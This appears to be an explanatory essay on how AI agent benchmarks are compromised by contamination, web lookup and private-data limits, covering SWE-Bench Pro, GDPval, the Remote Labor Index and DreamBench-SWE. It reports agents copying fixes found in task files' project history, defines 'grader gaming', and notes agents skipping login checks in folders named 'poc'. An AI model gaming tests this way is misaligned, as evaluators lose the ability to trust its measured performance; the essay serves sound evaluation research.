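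The top score may be slightly too high because Opus 5 in Claude Code was one of the four systems whose failures the researchers examined for signs of a faulty task. A task that unfairly failed Opus 5 was therefore more likely to be repaired or removed than one that unfairly failed only Haiku 5.5. The engineers' checks limit this bias, since a model's failure alone was not enough to change a task.

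The hard tasks separate the systems much more clearly than the full benchmark does, partly because Dan and colleagues chose tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. This selection makes low scores likely and could favor families whose failures did not influence it. Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Sonnet 5 by 1.7 points on the full benchmark but trailed it by 29 points on the hard tasks. There are only 51 hard tasks, too few to rank the top four systems reliably.

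Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking the network does not prevent models from using memorized fixes. The projects and their fixes were public before the companies released these models, so a model may recall a fix from training, as models did on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 5's score of 99.4% shows that it can produce nearly all of these fixes without looking them up during the test, but some may come from memory.

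### When is looking something up cheating?

Programmers look things up all the time, so a ban on searching can make a test less realistic. A company running an old version of Django would be pleased if its agent found the official fix for a bug instead of inventing one. On SWE-Bench Pro, finding the official fix defeats the purpose, which is to test whether the agent can fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

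A definition from CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, covers both cases. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the test works in practice, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". NIST explains that the definition depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. Testers do not have to decide whether the model knew it was breaking a rule, or whether there was a rule at all. An agent that searches for an error message and finds the fix without intending to cheat has still spoiled the measurement.

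CAISI calls this kind of cheating "solution contamination", in which an agent uses information that the evaluator didn't intend it to have and that wouldn't be available in the situation the test imitates. Copying a future fix is contamination, but reading a library's manual usually is not. The other kind of cheating is "grader gaming", in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

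The definition requires evaluators to decide what they intend before they see the results. Otherwise, they can call any surprising success cheating, and agents that interpret the task differently will get scores that are hard to compare. NIST points out that loopholes effectively penalize models that keep to the spirit of the instructions. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing the loopholes and stating clear rules in the prompt. When the aim is to measure coding skill, blocking access is better than only banning it in writing, because a ban alone makes the score depend partly on whether the agent obeys it.

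Blocking internet access completely has drawbacks. CAISI had allowed access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software they needed. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) notes that in tests of hacking ability, an agent without internet access may no longer represent a realistic threat, since real attackers are online. A safety team that tested only the offline agent could underestimate the danger.

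Evaluators can restrict web access without removing it entirely. Cursor let agents download software packages from an approved list of sites and blocked everything else. CAIS blocked only GitHub, which preserves more of the normal working environment but lets agents find copies of a fix on other sites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest giving every research agent the same closed collection of documents to search, so that the test still measures research skill. Buyers may find it most useful to see scores with both open and restricted web access, as Cursor reported them. The restricted score better indicates how an agent will do on new bugs in private code, while the open score also reflects how well the agent finds existing solutions.

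## Tests built on private or newly made data

Restricting web access only stops a system from looking up answers online. Custom data can also guard against training on the answers and tuning to the particular tasks, but few kinds of custom data guard against all three.

### Where custom data comes from

Besides SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, Deng and colleagues made 276 "commercial" tasks from the private code of 18 startups. This code was never public, so models are unlikely to have trained on it and agents cannot find the fixes online. Another 858 "held-out" tasks come from 12 open-source projects. The choice of tasks is secret, which makes it difficult to tune a model to them, but the code and fixes are public, so a model may still have memorized a fix.

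Experts can also write new tasks. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own work into 1,320 tasks covering 44 occupations. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Other experts compare the agent's version with the human's without knowing which is which. Models trained before the tasks were written could not have seen them, and a web search is unlikely to turn up the finished work. But the headline scores come from 220 tasks whose requests and files OpenAI has published, and OpenAI also runs a public automated grader, so developers can repeatedly test new versions of a system on those 220 tasks.

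According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's designers wrote its 113 coding tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned, and agents work without internet access.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) draws on a third source, paid work. It contains 240 projects in fields including game development, architecture and data analysis, collected mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the human's. The team has published 10 projects and keeps the other 230 private. Searches do not turn up the project descriptions, but some of the finished work is partly visible online, so the team blocks certain sites.

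The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain this rise, because the answers to nearly all the projects would have had to leak. Developers may have trained their models on similar work, but such training would also help real clients.

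An organization can also use its own records. Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, took 90 old bugs from Google's internal tracker. For each bug, an agent received the repaired code, without the bug report, the fix or the existing tests, and wrote new tests for it. The researchers then put the bug back, and the agent had detected it if at least one of the new tests failed. The code is private, but Google also makes Gemini, the model under test, so privacy alone does not rule out that Gemini had trained on the code.

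Finally, testers can build a task around a random secret, which an agent cannot memorize or guess in advance. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests whether coding agents remember earlier sessions. In a typical task, a reviewer tells the agent that future exports from one part of a project must carry a randomly generated marker. In a later session, the agent must write such an export without being given the marker again, and a hidden test passes only if the code reproduces it exactly.

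Agents without memory still passed 21 of 180 runs, compared with 82 to 97 for agents with memory systems, so some tasks apparently did not depend on the secret. Singh had already found this weakness in two of the ten task categories. The agent's working files do not include the benchmark's files, but Singh does not claim to have blocked network access.

| Data | Training | Lookup | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
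| SWE-Bench Pro, commercial tasks | Mostly closed | Closed online, but open if the task's files contain the fix | Mostly closed |
| SWE-Bench Pro, held-out tasks | Open | Open if agents have web access | Mostly closed |
| GDPval | Closed for models older than the tasks | Mostly closed | Open for the 220 released tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Mostly closed |
| Google's bug records | Depends on Google's training data | Mostly closed | Open to Google |
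| DreamBench-SWE | Closed for the secret | Closed unless the agent can reach the secret | Open |

### Why do scores fall on private code?

If a system does worse on private tasks than on public ones, contamination is an obvious possible cause. The best comparison comes from SWE-Bench Pro. The AI vendor Morph copied the scores below from Deng and colleagues' two leaderboards in September 2026. All four models ran in mini-swe-agent on both sets of tasks.

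| Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Drop in points, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

Every model did worse on the commercial tasks, and only Opus 4.6's drop could easily be due to chance. But the startups' code may be harder to work with. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of company codebases, which have elaborate build systems and many dependencies. Difficulty also varies within the public set. Every model fails more than 90% of the time on some projects, while certain models solve over half the tasks on others. A different selection of projects could therefore move the average by several points even without contamination.

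The commercial tasks might also be less fair. When Deng and colleagues removed the written requirements and function names from the public tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. If the commercial tasks have even slightly less complete descriptions, that will lower scores. OpenAI estimated that 30% of the public tasks were broken, but outsiders cannot audit the commercial ones.

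The differences between models are more informative than the average drop. Harder code should lower every model's score, while losing access to remembered or copied fixes should most affect the models that relied on them. GPT-5.4 lost about 11 points more than Opus 4.6, which fits the second explanation. However, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, and the comparison uses the largest and smallest drops among the four models. GPT-5.4 may also be worse at handling unfamiliar build systems.

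A small drop in score from public to private tasks does not prove that a model's results are free of contamination. According to Morph, a user reported in March 2026 that SWE-Bench Pro's task files included each project's full history, and that Opus 4.6 had found the fix there in 21 of 100 tasks. If the benchmark's private commercial tasks also included full project histories, Opus could have copied fixes in both sets, and comparing the two scores would not reveal it.

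Some reported drops between public and private tasks come mostly from unequal settings. Morph lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on the public tasks and 9.1% on the commercial ones, a drop of nearly 34 points, but the public score comes from runs of up to 250 turns. In 2025, Deng and colleagues allowed only 50 turns and $2 per task, and Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the public tasks. The commercial score seems to come from that earlier setup, so the drop under equal settings is probably about 8.5 points.

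The held-out tasks would allow a better check for tuning, because Deng and colleagues chose them to mirror the public set. A large drop in scores from the public set to the held-out set would be hard to explain by the difficulty of startup code. But Deng and colleagues do not plan to put the held-out results on the public leaderboards.

### How private data goes stale

A private test becomes less useful each time someone uses its scores to choose between systems. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of its scaffold on the same 30 private tasks. Every version has a true success rate of 80%, and their results vary independently. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 92% on average, even though no task has leaked.

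Using a test can also expose it. Unless testers run the model on their own computers, they have to send every task to the model's provider. They can keep the reference answers private, but the agent's correct solutions pass through the provider's servers along with the tasks. A contract may forbid the provider to train on this material, but the tester usually cannot check whether the provider complies.

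Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, raise a similar problem with tests that regularly add new tasks. The new tasks are supposed to be newer than the model's training data, but outsiders can rarely tell whether the developer trained the model further after the announced cutoff. New tasks may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes scores from different periods difficult to compare.

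It also matters who can see private test data. Most developers can't see GDPval's 1,100 unreleased tasks, but OpenAI can, and it makes some of the models tested on GDPval. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has trained on these tasks, but a competitor would have to trust that it hasn't.

Even a new task may resemble public material closely enough for familiarity to help. Musawi and Lu tested models on Caesar ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, the most familiar version, GPT-4o encoded or decoded 82% of English texts correctly. Its accuracy was only 34% with a shift of nine, and only 16% with a shift of three when the texts were nonsense words.

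Musawi and Lu attribute both drops to contamination. Another plausible explanation for the drop on nonsense words is that a model can guess the rest of an English word once it has decoded most of it. The effect of the shift is better evidence of contamination, although counting nine letters along may be slightly harder than counting three. Musawi and Lu wanted a test on which contamination gives no advantage. If they are right about the cause, their test does not meet that standard, because models have seen far more examples of some shifts than of others, even though anyone can generate new ciphers. The results date from 2024, and current models may do much better.

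### What should testers hold back?

New test data can be secret and still be too similar to the old data to support a broad claim. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) proposes that testers choose what to hold back based on how general an agent is supposed to be. The proposal has four levels, illustrated here with an airline's agent.

| Claim about the agent | Hold back | Example |
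|---|---|---|
| It does one task under known conditions | New samples | Booking changes for customers the developers have not seen |
| It does one task as conditions change | New conditions | Booking changes after the airline revises its policy or software |
| It does many tasks in one domain | New tasks | Lost luggage claims, if the developers had worked only with bookings |
| It works in any domain | New domains | Bookkeeping or legal research |

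GDPval's unreleased tasks are new samples from the same 44 occupations as the released ones. The full set has at least 30 tasks per occupation, and the public part has five. Good results on the unreleased tasks would suggest that an agent had not merely adapted to the 220 public tasks, but would be weak evidence of how it would perform in other occupations. CORE-Bench's 19 papers from other fields test the same job under new conditions. SWE-Bench Pro's commercial tasks do much the same for coding.

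Test data only needs to cover the tasks that a claim is about. An airline that wants an agent to handle booking changes has no reason to test it on legal research, but it should expect its booking policy to change and test how the agent handles such changes.

### 48% on one test of paid work and 2.5% on another

Custom data can remove most contamination, but the meaning of a score can still be unclear. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, both introduced in papers from October 2025, were meant to measure economically valuable work using material that models were unlikely to have seen. Experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work on GDPval as at least equal to the human expert's, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%.

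GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test different kinds of work, and neither score measures the share of paid work that an AI system can do. GDPval's tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and the request contains everything the agent needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on talking to other people or using a company's own software, and found that models did worse when the request gave less context. The average project in the Remote Labor Index took 28.9 hours, and many involve design, audio or video. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming and projects that require dealing with a client, and their final set covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork.

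Construct validity is therefore the main burden for a test on new data, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to examine. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. That sounds reassuring, but agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time:

0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951

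If they each passed 41.3% at random, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so measuring agreement on current agents would be much more informative. Outsiders can inspect the evaluation software and the 10 public projects, but not the other 230.

The Google study has similar limits. Tufano and colleagues kept only bugs that programmers had fixed by changing a single file of production code, so the results may not apply to bugs that involve several parts of a system. Nobody outside Google can rerun the test or look for faulty tasks.

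DreamBench-SWE's exact markers make grading simple but narrow what the benchmark measures. An agent whose notes preserve the meaning of an instruction but shorten the marker will fail. The memory system with the most passes (97 of 180) stored text word for word. Singh does not claim that it was better than the others, and the markers would favor that kind of storage. In everyday work, an agent more often needs to remember what a reviewer wanted than to reproduce a random string.

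### What can 30 tasks show?

Custom tests are often small because they are expensive. For GDPval, experts made nine comparisons per task for each model, each taking over an hour on average. With 220 tasks, that is about 2,000 hours of expert time per model. A company that builds its own test may have only a few dozen tasks.

Suppose an agent passes 24 of 30, or 80%. Wilson's method, which also works for scores below 100%, gives this 95% interval, where p is the score, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96:

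(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

= (0.800 + 0.064 ± 0.157) ÷ 1.128

= 63% to 90%

The agent's true failure rate might be as low as one task in ten or higher than one in three. If a second agent passes 21 of the 30 tasks, the company has little evidence that the first is better. To estimate an 80% success rate to within 5 percentage points, the company would need about 250 tasks, slightly more than the Remote Labor Index contains.

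Repeating the same tasks does not solve the problem. If an agent always passes the same 24 tasks and always fails the other six, running each task five times produces 120 passes in 150 runs. Treating those runs as 150 separate tasks would give an interval of 73% to 86%, but the company has learned nothing more about how the agent would do on a new task. DreamBench-SWE's 180 runs likewise come from 60 tasks run three times each, so Singh's main analysis groups the runs by task.

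The interval also accounts only for chance in which tasks were selected, and it assumes they are a random sample of the work the company cares about. If someone picked 30 tasks because they were easy to grade, the true success rate on ordinary work could lie well outside the interval.

A small test can still be worth running. An agent that fails 25 of 30 ordinary tasks is probably not ready, and reading those failures may be more useful than a precise score.

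### New tasks still depend on their wording

Software can now write new tasks with little effort, so a tester can generate a fresh set for every evaluation. *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) did this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

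A Llama model turned these payoffs into stories without stating the numbers. Robinson and Burden varied the topic, the relationship between the players and whether the world was real or imaginary, with 100 stories for each combination. They showed each story to a model twice, swapping the labels of the two choices so that a preference for "A" or "B" would cancel out.

GPT-4o's rate of cooperation depended on whether a story's world was real or imaginary, but the effect varied between stories. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated 98% of the time when the world was real and 37% when it was imaginary. In some other stories, the imaginary world raised cooperation. These shifts canceled out, so the average was 59% in both worlds. A test that used only one story setting could have reported a rate far from that average.

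The stories differ in more than style, so this is not a pure case of prompt sensitivity. Betraying an ally may have consequences that betraying a stranger does not, although the prompts told models to ignore future ones. The Llama model may also have changed the stakes when it put the payoffs into words. New stories prevent a model from relying on memorized ones, but the tendencies of the model that writes them can affect the results. For example, when Robinson and Burden asked for 20 stories at once, Llama began to repeat characters and plots.

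Standing instructions also affect results on new tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work and look at its finished files as images. GPT-5 then inspected its own files in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The team wrote the prompt after seeing GPT-5's mistakes on GDPval, so some of the gain may come from tuning to the test, although the advice is general. In the Google study, two agents used the same model and tools, but one was told to write down what the code should do before testing it. That agent detected 63.2% of the bugs over five runs, 9.8 percentage points more than the other. Both studies changed the content of the instructions, not just the wording, and kept the model and tasks the same.

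Some of the text that affects an agent is outside the prompts the tester wrote. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of which cloud provider an agent chooses when the request does not name one. The agent chose Azure, Microsoft's own service. The test ran under the user name "azureuser", which appeared in every file path the agent saw. In other tests, agents working in folders with names such as "poc" (for "proof of concept") skipped login checks and took other shortcuts that suit throwaway code.

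The operating system can also affect a model's choices. When Microsoft gave four models the same requests on Windows and Linux, several chose Microsoft's .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. Scores can change from day to day because an agent's software updates itself and changes its standing instructions, which the tester may never see.

Microsoft reports no scores for these effects, and the team could not tell whether the agent would have chosen Azure anyway. Repeating the test under a neutral user name would have helped to answer that. Microsoft recommends neutral folder names, fixed tool versions and a written record of the environment, but also a test environment that matches the one people use. These aims can conflict. If a company's developers work on Windows in folders called "demo", a score from a neutral Linux machine may not reflect how the agent will perform for them.
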